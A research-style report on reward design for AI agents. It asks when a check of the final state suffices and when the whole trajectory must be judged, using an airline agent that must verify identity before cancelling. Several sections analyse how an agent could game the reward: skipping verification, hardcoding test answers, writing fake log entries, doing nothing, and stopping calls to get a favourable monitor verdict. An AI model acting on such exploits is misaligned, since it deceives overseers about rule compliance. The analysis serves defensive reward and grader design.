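# Which agent behaviours need trajectory-level rather than outcome-level reward

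## What is the difference between rewarding an outcome and rewarding a trajectory?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards. An *outcome-level reward* depends only on the state of things when a run ends, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a booking is gone from a database. A *trajectory-level reward* can depend on anything that happened during the run, including steps that don't show in the end result. Outcome-level rewards can capture much of what people want from a machine, but it is not always obvious what they miss.

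The difference now matters in practice because of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a search function or a booking system. According to *My FAULT* (2026), a paper on how to train them, agents typically learn from "terminal rewards", or scores given at the end of a task. Such a score can be based on the final result alone or on the steps the agent took, and people often confuse when a score is given with what it is based on.

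### Basic vocabulary

The standard terms come from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is whatever learns and decides, and the *environment* is everything outside it. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives a description of the environment, the *state* s_t, and picks an *action* a_t. One step later the environment returns a number, the *reward* R_{t+1}, together with a new state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. One complete run is an *episode*, and its states and actions in order form the *trajectory*:

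τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. The usual measure is the *discounted return*,

G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the return.

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and γ. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on anything earlier. The textbook treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include every aspect of the past that affects the future.

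Reward functions normally obey the same restriction. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on the history. That is a *Markov reward*. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, write the unrestricted version as r: (S × A)* → ℝ, a function from any sequence of states and actions to a number. (Reward machines are one compact way of writing such a function down.)

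In this notation, an outcome-level reward has the form f(s_T) and a trajectory-level reward has the form g(s₀, a₀, …, s_T). Every f is also a g, so an outcome-level reward is never strictly necessary, but it is easier to learn. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. An agent with thirteen tools can produce about 138 billion different sequences of ten tool calls, even ignoring the arguments it passes to each tool.

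### An airline agent cancels a booking

Suppose an airline requires its service agent to verify a customer's identity before cancelling a booking. In one run, the agent asks for the email address on file, looks up the account and cancels the booking. In another, it cancels using only the booking number, without verifying the customer's identity. Both times it tells the customer that the booking is cancelled. Looking up an account only reads the database, so both runs leave the database in the same final state, and a reward computed from that state is the same for both.

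Discounting favours the shortcut. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 after its last action if the final database is right, and γ = 0.9. The careful run takes four actions, so its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The shortcut takes two, so its return is 0.9. An agent that maximises return will learn to skip the check.

The running example is lightly adapted from a published test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. In the shop, the agent must authenticate every customer by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. In the airline, the agent needs only the user ID, the reservation ID and a reason before cancelling a booking. The running example applies the shop's authentication rule to the airline.

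The benchmark gives no partial credit. An agent scores only if the final database equals the goal database and its messages contain certain required facts. Conversations about the same request can go in countless ways, so Yao and colleagues wrote each task to have only one correct final database, which let them replace slow and noisy human judgment with a comparison. They acknowledged that a full score may be "necessary but not sufficient", since the agent might process a return without the explicit confirmation that the rules demand. The benchmark allows additional checks on actions, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that in most tasks they don't count towards the main reward.

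*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines a real run from the benchmark's successor in which a customer with seven reservations wanted the duplicates cancelled. The agent cancelled the correct two and scored 1.0 on the database comparison. A second grader, which checked the whole transcript against the written rules, gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had combined a tool call with a message to the customer four times, made a few subjective remarks, and never re-checked that the cancellations went through. These faults were small, but the database comparison would also have given 1.0 to a run with a serious fault if the final database was the same.

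Adding impostors to the training calls gives the agent a reason to verify callers in general. The right final database then depends on who is calling, so an agent that never verifies will cancel some bookings it should have left alone. But the database check can still score a single run wrongly, because an agent that skips verification gets full marks whenever the caller happens to be genuine.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives well-known advice that seems to conflict with rewarding trajectories. It says a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In its chess example, an agent that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. I accept this advice where the steps are only means to an end, and the airline can too.

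The airline wants verification as well as a cancelled booking. Verification happens in the middle of the run, and the agent can cancel the booking without it.

### Evidence and timing

A reward designer makes two choices, often without noticing that they are separate. One is whether the reward can depend on the whole history or only on the end state. The other is whether the agent receives the reward at every step or once at the end. Either option in the first choice can be combined with either option in the second, as the airline case shows.

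| | Paid once, at the end | Paid at every step |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence: end state only** | After the call, a script compares the database with the goal and pays 1 or 0. *Outcome supervision, in the form of a final-answer check, belongs here.* | The same script runs after the call, and every action in the call receives its 1 or 0. |
| **Evidence: whole history** | After the call, a reviewer reads the transcript and pays 1 only if the agent verified the customer and then cancelled. | A monitor follows the call and deducts a point the moment the agent cancels without having verified. *Process supervision belongs here.* |

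Skipping verification doesn't reduce the agent's reward in either column of the top row. Spreading the database verdict over every action produces more reward values, but none of them depends on whether the agent did the identity check. In the bottom row, skipping the check reduces the reward in both columns.

A reward given once, at the end of a run, can still depend on the whole trajectory. This is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that a single final score judges only the final state. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that receives one yes-or-no verdict per run, based on its complete trajectory. Its motivating examples are self-driving cars and a robot that folds clothes. Both would be judged at the end, but the verdicts need different evidence. An inspector can judge the folding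 from the pile of clothes, but judging the car requires a record of the drive, because a car that ran a red light arrives at the same address as one that stopped.

Abel and colleagues mention an older distinction between two roles of reward, defining the task and leaving a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps the agent learn it efficiently. The timing of the reward mostly affects the second role. The evidence used to compute the reward limits which tasks the designer can define at all.

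How much does late payment hurt when the evidence is complete? Less than one might think, at least in theory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner that sees many recorded trajectories, each with only its total reward. The learner fits a step-by-step reward function whose sums match the totals, fills in the missing step rewards, and then runs any ordinary algorithm on the result. The error in judging a policy is then at most of the order of

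H^{3/2} · √(C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n)

Here H is the length of a run, n the number of recorded runs, |ℛ| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures how much more often the new policy takes an action in a given state than the recorded runs did. The disadvantage of giving reward only at the end of a run grows only polynomially with H, provided the recorded runs cover what the new policy will do. But if the careful call and the shortcut always receive the same total reward, recording more runs can't provide the missing evidence to tell them apart.

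### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Research on language models that solve problems in written steps distinguishes *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback on the final result, from *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but sound reasoning steps required process feedback or a learned reward model that emulated it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that process supervision worked clearly better on harder problems, where their best step-trained reward model selected a correct solution 78.2% of the time.

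Outcome reward and trajectory reward are at opposite corners of the table because they differ in both evidence and timing. A direct comparison between them therefore can't show which of the two differences caused a change in results.

A smaller experiment by Lightman and colleagues comes close to separating the two. They trained three series of reward models (models that learn to score solutions) on identical sets of solutions, with a large reward model standing in for human labellers:

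- one series learned only whether the final answer was right;
- one received a single label per solution, positive only if every step was correct;
- one received a label for each step, up to the first mistake.

The single label on the whole history worked noticeably better than the final-answer check. The paper attributes this to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which the final-answer check marks as correct. Step labels, which add only the location of the first mistake, worked better still. So judging the whole history helped, and so did finer feedback. However, the reward models were scored on how often they chose a solution with the right final answer, so this is weak evidence about rules that an agent can break without changing the end result.

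The outcome-supervised reward model of Uesato and colleagues is a real example of the top right corner of the table. It was trained with a label on every step, but each label recorded only whether the final answer was correct. Even so, its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with its training labels. The model could learn to recognise bad steps because it read them, and in school arithmetic they tend to occur with wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset. It would be unwise to rely on it in the airline example. If every caller in the training data is genuine, the final databases don't show whether the agent verified the caller, so labels based on them can't teach a reward model to value verification.

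Human labels for each step of a trajectory are expensive, so a learned judge usually scores the steps instead. *VeriGate* (2026) describes final-answer rewards as hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, whereas learned step scores can be biased and open to *reward hacking*, in which the system collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

### Two words with several meanings

The meaning of "outcome" varies across this literature. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, defines it narrowly as the final state of the environment, and defines the transcript or trajectory as the complete record of the run. An agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample grader for a refund request requires both a processed refund in the final state and a call to an identity-verification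 tool in the transcript.

Jia and colleagues use "outcome" much more broadly, to mean the sum of the rewards for all steps or, for a language model, the overall quality of its reasoning. Even Lightman and colleagues were unsure whether proper outcome supervision meant checking the final answer or putting a single label on all steps, though they leaned towards the latter.

On the broad reading, an outcome can include the entire history, so the careful call and the shortcut have different outcomes. Every trajectory-level reward is then also an outcome-level reward, which removes the distinction. From here on, "outcome" means only what an observer can find out from the state in which the run ends. That depends on what the state records. If an airline logged every identity check in its database, the final state would show whether the agent had done one. The exact test for when a final-state check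 is enough therefore depends on such records.

"Trajectory-level" is easier to misread, because papers on training agents often use it to mean nearly the opposite of what it means here. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several runs at the same task and gives every token (roughly, every word) of a run the same credit. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) calls this the trajectory level, although the reward comes only from the finished product, and *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase "trajectory-level outcome advantage". Both papers use the term to describe how widely the trainer spreads the credit, whereas this report uses it to describe the evidence on which the reward is based. A pass mark based on the final database is therefore still an outcome-level reward,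 even if the trainer applies it to every token of the call.

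## When is a check of the final state enough?

A check of the final state is enough when all runs that end in the same state deserve the same verdict. The careful call and the shortcut don't meet this condition, because they leave identical databases but deserve different verdicts.

### The test and its proof

Let O(τ) stand for everything the check reads once trajectory τ has ended. That may be the whole final state or only part of it, such as one table of a database. Let V(τ) stand for the verdict the designer wants, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. Call a trajectory *reachable* if some agent could produce it in the environment. Then:

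A check that reads only O(τ) can give the right verdict on every reachable trajectory if and only if reachable trajectories with the same O(τ) always have the same V(τ).

Two trajectories that break the condition form an *indistinguishable pair*.

Suppose such a pair exists. The check is a function c of what it reads, so c(O(τ₁)) = c(O(τ₂)). The right verdicts differ, so c is wrong about one of the two. Now suppose no such pair exists. For each observation y that some reachable trajectory produces, pick any such trajectory and let c(y) be its right verdict. All reachable trajectories that produce y deserve the same verdict, so the choice doesn't matter and c is right about every reachable trajectory.

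*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proves the first half for randomised checks too. It studies AI agents that keep a memory over long periods, and asks whether a proposed update to that memory was authorised. Two requests can propose the same new memory, one with credentials from an authorised person and the other with credentials from someone the rules exclude. An evaluator that reads only the new memory approves both with the same probability p. It therefore rejects the authorised request with probability 1 − p and approves the unauthorised one with probability p, so its two error rates always add up to 1. The evaluator can lower that total only if it reads more than the new memory.

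The second half of the proof shows that a correct check exists, but writing one may still be hard. For example, a finished mathematical proof contains all the evidence needed to judge whether it is valid, yet graders still misjudge proofs.

O(τ) can contain less than the final state. A coding agent might solve a task properly, or it might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers. Both programs pass the test suite, so they form an indistinguishable pair for a check that reads only the test results. A reviewer can tell them apart by reading the source code, without seeing the trajectory, so a closer check of the final state is enough.

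The airline's problem is different because the final database doesn't contain the evidence. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and in their model only writing changes the environment. Two calls with the same writes in the same order therefore end in the same database, whatever the agent looked up or said. A database check can't enforce a rule about lookups or messages if an agent can break the rule and still make the same writes.

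Rules of this kind are common. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) classed 2,175 of 2,586 grading criteria for a personal-assistant agent as about the outcome and 411 as about the process, such as whether the agent consulted a particular bank account before reporting a total. Many of the actions these process criteria covered left no record in the final state.

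A grader that doesn't see the trajectory can sometimes infer correctly how the agent behaved. Gandalf, one of the automated graders that Sanayei and colleagues tested, reads the final state and the agent's closing message but not the record of its actions. It scored 0.90 on the 411 process criteria, where 1 is perfect, against 0.97 for their own grader, which also reads that record. Some of the process had left traces in the final state, and Gandalf may have inferred some of the rest from the closing message. Sanayei and colleagues then planted faults in other runs, many of them visible only in the record of actions. Gandalf flagged 52% of the faulty runs and 43% of the matching clean ones, which is little better than chance. Inferring the process from the outcome works as long as careless runs tend to look careless at the end, but training against the grader gives an agent a reason to make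 them look careful.

### Adding a history variable

If the airline adds a field v, "identity verified", to the state, a check of the final state can then distinguish the careful call from the shortcut. The field starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the customer's details match an account, so the careful call ends with v = 1 and the shortcut with v = 0.

This simple version has a hole. An agent could cancel first and verify afterwards, and the call would still end with v = 1. The rule is about order, so the state needs a field that depends on order. Let b start at 0 and change permanently to 1 if the agent cancels while v = 0:

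| Call | Database correct | v at the end | b at the end | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify, then cancel | Yes | 1 | 0 | Acceptable |
| Cancel without verifying | Yes | 0 | 1 | Unacceptable |
| Cancel, then verify | Yes | 1 | 1 | Unacceptable |

A reward that is 1 only when the database is correct and b = 0 scores all three calls correctly, and it depends only on the final state. So "verify before you cancel" needs a trajectory-level reward if the airline's state is just the bookings database, but not if the state also includes b.

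Fields like v and b are *history variables*, a tool for proving programs correct. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, a guide for engineers who write formal specifications, trace them back to at least the 1970s. Their example is a server that receives whole numbers one at a time and answers whether each is the highest so far, the lowest, both or neither. The server needs to store only the highest and lowest numbers received. Those two numbers aren't enough to reconstruct the full set of inputs, but a history variable can hold that set by starting empty and adding each new input, without changing the server's answers. Lamport and Merz also mention rules like the airline's, which require one kind of action to come before another. Such a rule becomes a condition on single states once a variable records which actions have occurred.

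Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), give exact conditions for adding such a variable safely. Roughly, each step of the enlarged system must match a step of the original or leave the original part unchanged, and every step that was possible before must remain possible, whatever value the new variable has. They prove that the enlarged system then has the same visible behaviour as the original. For the airline, adding b therefore takes no options away from the agent. It can still use the shortcut, but b now records that it did.

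Lamport and Merz point out that nobody has to build a history variable into the real system, because it exists only to make the proof work. But a reward script can read b only if some running system stores it during the call and keeps it until the script runs.

That is easy to get wrong. The model of Cao and colleagues divides the environment into a lasting database and a temporary "session" that includes whether the customer is authenticated, so the session is the natural place for v. But if the system deletes the session when the customer hangs up, a later check can't use v. Their model also treats lookups as actions that change nothing, whereas under the shop's rules the agent authenticates a customer by looking them up. A system built on that model would need a separate write to set v.

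### Using a log as evidence

Most companies keep a log instead of designing a special field for every rule. A log is a single history variable that records many events. It makes a final-state check sufficient if the log is complete, the agent can't alter it, and the check reads it.

A log is complete here if it contains every fact the verdict depends on. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) shows that a checker can answer more questions when more evidence is kept. From the final shopping cart, it can determine the end result. With the transcript and the state of the shop as well, it can also determine which actions the agent took, whether the agent's claims matched the catalogue and why the conversation ended. To judge whether the agent used a suitable tool for each request, the checker also needs the simulator's record of what the customer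 had asked for by that point.

Summarizing a log can remove facts that a check needs. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In some of them, safeguards reviewed a digest of the evidence before the agent changed the database. The digest left out the order status and the customer's authentication, so the safeguards rejected valid requests. Verified customers could not be told apart from unverified ones in the digest, although the full record showed the difference.

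Gaps in a log also make the reward hard to set. He and Yu's verifier returns "invalid" when evidence contradicts a claim and "indeterminate" when required evidence is missing. A reward has to be a number, so the designer must choose one for indeterminate runs. Full reward encourages the agent to cause gaps if it can, while zero reward penalises careful runs whenever the logging fails.

The condition that the agent can't alter the log gets less attention. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) observes that earlier work argued for reading logs without asking who wrote them. Suppose the airline's agent types "identity verified" into a notes field. An agent that skipped the check can type the same words, so the final state again can't distinguish the two cases. It would be better for the lookup tool to write the entry. He and Yu likewise require a trusted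 service to supply the evidence independently of whoever makes the claim.

Even an authentic log entry can mislead. He and Yu warn that a signature proves who made a record but not that its contents are true. In the airline example, the lookup tool can truthfully record that someone entered the right email address, but the agent might have copied that address from the customer's profile instead of asking for it. To detect this, the log would also have to show that the customer supplied the address.

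The check also has to use the evidence available to it. τ-bench has the whole conversation when it scores a run, but its standard reward ignores most of it. Giving a judge the transcript isn't always enough either. Im's human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent changed the database although the rules forbade it. A language model judge with the full transcript passed at least 10 of them. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one took place, though it learned whether a change was called for from the benchmark's answer key, which a real airline wouldn't have. A forbidden change normally shows in the final database, so the simple rule could outperform the judge here without reading the conversation.

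### Making the violation impossible

The test applies only to reachable trajectories, so a designer can also remove an indistinguishable pair by making the bad trajectory unreachable. The lookup tool could issue a one-time code after a successful match, and the cancellation tool could require that code. Every call that ends in a cancelled booking would then include a successful match first, so the database alone would be enough to check the order of the two steps.

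τ-bench already does this for some rules. Yao and colleagues built the shop's exchange tool to return an error if the order hasn't been delivered, so no agent can use it to exchange an undelivered order. The airline's cancellation tool has no such protection. The written policy lists the conditions for cancelling and warns the agent that the tool doesn't check them.

Blocking is a stronger intervention than recording because it makes some trajectories impossible. A history variable leaves them all possible, as Abadi and Lamport's conditions require. The block still needs a record, since the cancellation tool must check whether a match has occurred, but it uses the record before the damage is done, which is a considerable advantage when actions are irreversible.

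Blocking has limits, though. An agent that can edit the database directly can bypass the cancellation tool. Some rules are also hard to turn into preconditions. The airline requires the customer's explicit consent, for example, and software would have to interpret the conversation to decide whether "I suppose so" counts. Blocking can stop a forbidden step but can't make an agent take a required one, a distinction formalized as safety versus liveness. The block also has to work. In Im's experiment, agents without safeguards made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and adding safeguards produced no statistically significant reduction.

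### When will an agent exploit the gap?

An indistinguishable pair shows that the check can be wrong. Whether an agent learns to exploit this depends on what it gains. An *exploitable gap* is an indistinguishable pair in which the unacceptable trajectory is easier for the agent than the acceptable one, or more likely to pass the check.

Suppose the airline pays a reward of 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise. Careful calls pass with probability 0.70, because some genuine customers can't remember which email address they used and the agent never gets as far as cancelling. Calls that skip verification pass with probability 0.95. If the agent takes the shortcut in a fraction p of its calls, its expected reward is

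0.70(1 − p) + 0.95p = 0.70 + 0.25p

This rises steadily with p, so the best policy is to skip verification every time. The agent gets more reward for breaking the rule than for following it.

The numbers could also be reversed. If customers often misread their booking numbers, and opening the account lets the agent notice the mistake, careful calls might pass with probability 0.95 and shortcuts with 0.70. The expected reward is then 0.95 − 0.25p, which is highest when the agent always verifies. A successful shortcut still leaves the same database as a successful careful call, but the agent has no reason to take the shortcut, so a final-state reward may be good enough for training.

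A check of the final state is still a poor way to measure how often an agent breaks the rule. If the agent skips verification in 10% of its calls, 7% of all calls break the rule and get a full score. An airline that looked only at the pass rate wouldn't notice these violations.

Discounting can also favour the shortcut even when it passes less often. In the earlier example, the careful call took four actions and the shortcut two, so discounting multiplies their rewards by γ³ and γ. With the reversed probabilities and γ = 0.9, the careful call is worth about 0.69 and the shortcut 0.63. With γ = 0.85, they are worth about 0.58 and 0.60, so the shortcut earns more. To tell whether a gap is exploitable, a designer therefore needs to know both the pass rates and how much discounting reduces each reward.

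The same arithmetic shows how much checking would remove the incentive. With the original numbers, if a reviewer reads a random fraction d of the transcripts and gives 0 to any call that skipped verification, the shortcut is worth 0.95(1 − d), which is less than 0.70 once d exceeds about 0.26. This assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that the agent can't predict which calls the reviewer will read.

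τ-bench itself contained an exploitable gap. In some airline tasks, the correct response is to look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse the refund. That leaves the database unchanged, and so does ignoring the customer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing at all passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In the original experiments of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024, passed about 35% of the airline tasks. Doing nothing takes no effort, and in a task of this kind it can't fail, whereas an agent that engages with the customer might grant the refund by mistake. An agent in training wouldn't learn to do nothing everywhere, because most tasks require a change to the database. It could learn to stop working whenever a request looked likely to end in a refusal.

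### Is every trajectory requirement really a state requirement?

If one extra field can turn a rule about the past into a rule about the final state, perhaps no rule ever needed the trajectory. In principle this is right. Define a larger state that contains the whole history so far:

s̃_t = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t)

Any trajectory-level reward g(s₀, a₀, …, s_T) then depends only on the final state s̃_T. Abadi and Lamport use nearly the same construction in one of their proofs, where each state of a machine consists of the current visible state and the sequence of all visible states up to that point.

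But somebody still has to record the history, protect it from the agent and include it in the check. If an airline's database contains only bookings, checking its final state is not enough, even though checking a richer database would be.

The larger state also makes learning harder. Two calls that differ in a single early action never share a state afterwards, so the agent can't directly reuse what it learned in one call when it handles the next. Abel and colleagues worried about this explosion in the number of histories, and treating each history as a state doesn't reduce that number.

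The standard definition of a state does not supply the missing facts either, because it covers only what affects the future. Once the agent has cancelled a booking, whether it verified the customer may make no difference to what happens next. A state that is complete enough for prediction can therefore omit whether the agent verified the customer, even though the verdict depends on it.

The objection does have a practical use. Before building a grader that reads entire transcripts, a designer should ask whether adding one column to the database would be enough. For the airline's rule, b is a single bit, which is much easier to store and check than a conversation. But someone has to choose the column before the call. If the number server keeps only its highest and lowest inputs, nobody can tell later whether it ever received a 7. Likewise, if the airline decides next year that agents should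 have explained the refund terms before cancelling, it will need the transcripts to judge this year's calls, because b doesn't record whether they did.

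## What do safety and liveness say about a requirement?

The airline wants its agent to verify the customer before cancelling, and it also wants the booking cancelled. If the agent cancels without verifying, nothing it does later in the call can repair the violation, whereas an agent that hasn't cancelled yet hasn't violated the second requirement, because it still can. In 1977 Leslie Lamport named these two kinds of requirement. Informally, a *safety property* states that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* states that something good eventually does. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm, so "Never use the word 'sorry'" is also a safety property.

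### The definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the ideas of safety and liveness precise. It models a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a requirement as the set P of all sequences that meet it. If a run ends, its last state repeats forever. For an agent, each element can also list the events of that step, such as a cancellation, and the elements added after the run ends list no events.

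Write S^ω for the set of infinite sequences, S* for the set of finite ones, σ_i for the first i elements of σ, and αβ for α followed by β. P is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

for every σ ∈ S^ω with σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ_iβ ∉ P for every β ∈ S^ω

A beginning of this kind is a *bad prefix*. P is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes at all:

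for every α ∈ S*, there is a β ∈ S^ω such that αβ ∈ P

For "never cancel before verifying", a bad prefix is any beginning of a call in which the agent cancels without first verifying. "Eventually cancel" has no bad prefix, because even after a thousand steps without cancelling, the agent can still cancel at the next step.

When a safety property is violated, the bad thing must happen at some identifiable point, but the good thing that a liveness property requires need not. One of Alpern and Schneider's liveness examples is a process that makes progress infinitely often, which it never finishes doing.

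The continuation β can be any sequence, even one that the environment would never allow. If the flight departs during the call and the system then refuses cancellations, "eventually cancel" is still a liveness property, but a monitor that detects the departure can report a failure immediately.

### Splitting a requirement in two

"Verify before cancelling, and do eventually cancel" has bad prefixes, so it isn't a liveness property. It isn't a safety property either, because an endless call with no cancellation violates it without ever reaching a bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider used topology to prove that every property, including this one, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) gives a shorter proof, which goes as follows in plain terms.

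Let cl(P), the *closure* of P, be the set of infinite sequences whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of some sequence in P. Let L be the set of infinite sequences that are in P or outside cl(P).

1. cl(P) contains P, because a sequence in P is itself a continuation of each of its beginnings.
2. cl(P) is a safety property. If σ is outside it, some beginning α of σ has no continuation in P. Every other sequence that starts with α is then outside cl(P) for the same reason, so α is a bad prefix.
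3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, every continuation of α is outside cl(P), and so is in L.
4. The sequences in both cl(P) and L are exactly those in P, because L adds to P only sequences that are outside cl(P).

For the airline, the theorem gives the two demands a person would have written down. A call that so far has no unverified cancellation can always still become correct, since the agent can verify and then cancel. So cl(P) is "never cancel before verifying". L contains the correct calls and the calls with an unverified cancellation. Together those are all the calls that contain a cancellation, so L is "eventually cancel".

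The careful call satisfies both the safety and liveness parts of the requirement, while the shortcut satisfies only the liveness part. An agent that never changes a booking satisfies only the safety part, just as it would satisfy any rule that only forbids cancellations.

A requirement doesn't always split into the safety and liveness rules it was written as. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) describes an agent that shops for a concert ticket and must always bookmark the cheapest offer so far. Its owner also requires it to settle eventually on a particular ticket that costs 100 euros. Once the agent bookmarks a cheaper ticket, the first rule forbids it from returning to the 100-euro one. The combined requirement has then failed while offers are still coming in, though neither rule has failed on its own. The theorem's safety part is therefore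 stricter than the bookmarking rule, because it also excludes any bookmark under 100 euros.

Two liveness properties can contradict each other. "Eventually speak only English" and "eventually speak only French" each have no bad prefix, but no call can satisfy both. A designer who checks requirements one at a time can miss such a conflict.

The theorem extends to properties with numerical values, such as rewards. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) proves that any such property is the minimum of a safe part and a live part. For the airline, the safe part could start at 1 and drop permanently to 0 at an unverified cancellation, while the live part is 1 if the agent ever cancels and 0 otherwise. The minimum is then 1 only for calls in which the agent cancels and never does so without verification.

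### Linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, is a language for writing such requirements down. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models. LTL adds four main operators to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
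| X p (next) | p holds one step later | X verify: the next action is an identity check |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬disclose: the agent never discloses another customer's data |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F cancel: the agent cancels at some point |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬cancel U verify: the agent verifies at some point and doesn't cancel before then |

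"Until" is itself a mixture, and Alpern and Schneider use it as an example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. The *weak until*, p W q, drops the demand that q ever happens. With it, the airline's whole requirement is

(¬cancel W verify) ∧ F cancel

A formula's class is often visible from its operators. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) explains that F and U need something to happen within finite time, whereas G and W hold unless something breaks them within finite time. A formula built from events with "and", "or", X, G and W is always a safety property if "not" appears only directly in front of events.

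Agent developers already write rules of this form. *Soteria* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents' tool calls, gives one close to the running example, in which the agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that reservation. The task has a separate condition on the final state of the environment. *AgentLTL* (2026) illustrates the need for such rules with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The runs reach the same correct answer by different steps, so a check of the answer passes both.

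### When the episode ends

A monitor following a call can't report a violation of "eventually cancel" while the call might still continue, because no finite prefix rules out a later cancellation. But calls do end, and the airline needs to know whether the requirement was met.

One solution is to add a deadline. "Cancel within ten steps" is a safety property, because any ten steps without a cancellation form a bad prefix. Henzinger (1992) observed more generally in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, although a response at some unspecified time is a classic case of liveness. A hard limit on the length of every call has the same effect on every requirement. If no call can last longer than 50 steps, every violation is final by step 50, and the distinction between safety and liveness reduces to whether a violation can become final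 earlier.

The other solution is to build the ending into the logic. LTLf has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on finite, complete sequences. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) sets out its rules. "Eventually p" means that p holds at some step up to and including the last, "always p" means that it holds at every step up to and including the last, and "next p" is false at the last step because there is no next one. Every formula is either true or false once the run is over. Gianola and colleagues consider LTLf a natural choice for systems that run for an unbounded but finite number of steps. A customer-service call fits that description well.

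Finite runs have a surprising effect on requirements that combine "always" and "eventually". On infinite sequences, GF p ("always eventually p") means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p ("eventually always p") means that from some step on p holds forever. A light that blinks forever satisfies the first with p = "on" but not the second. On a finite sequence with steps 0 to n, the two are equivalent:

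- GF p means that for every step i there is a step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, at which p holds. For i = n, the only candidate is j = n, so p must hold at the last step. Conversely, if p holds at step n, then j = n works for every i.
- FG p means that there is a step i such that p holds at every step from i to n. Those steps include n, so p must hold at the last step. Conversely, if p holds at step n, then i = n works.

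De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that both formulas mean only that p holds at the last step. If p is a fact about the state, either formula can be checked from the final state alone.

Suppose the airline requires its agent to keep bringing the customer's file up to date, and writes this as GF up-to-date. In LTLf, an agent can satisfy this formula by correcting the file just before hanging up, even if it has neglected the file until then. If the airline objects to that neglect, it needs a deadline, such as "the file is never out of date for more than five steps in a row". Whether the agent meets this deadline depends on the trajectory.

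When the run stops also matters a great deal. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses monitors that give a provisional verdict by treating the run so far as complete. For a flashing light that should be on infinitely often, this verdict depends only on whether the light was on when the observation stopped. This is a nuisance for engineers, and an agent that decides when to end the call could exploit it by stopping when the verdict is favourable.

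The collapse occurs only when "always" and "eventually" are directly adjacent. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G(ask → F answer), "every question eventually gets an answer", remains meaningful on finite runs. It holds exactly when no question is still open at the end. A final-state check can test this if the state records whether any question is open, which takes one bit, but a database of bookings doesn't record that.

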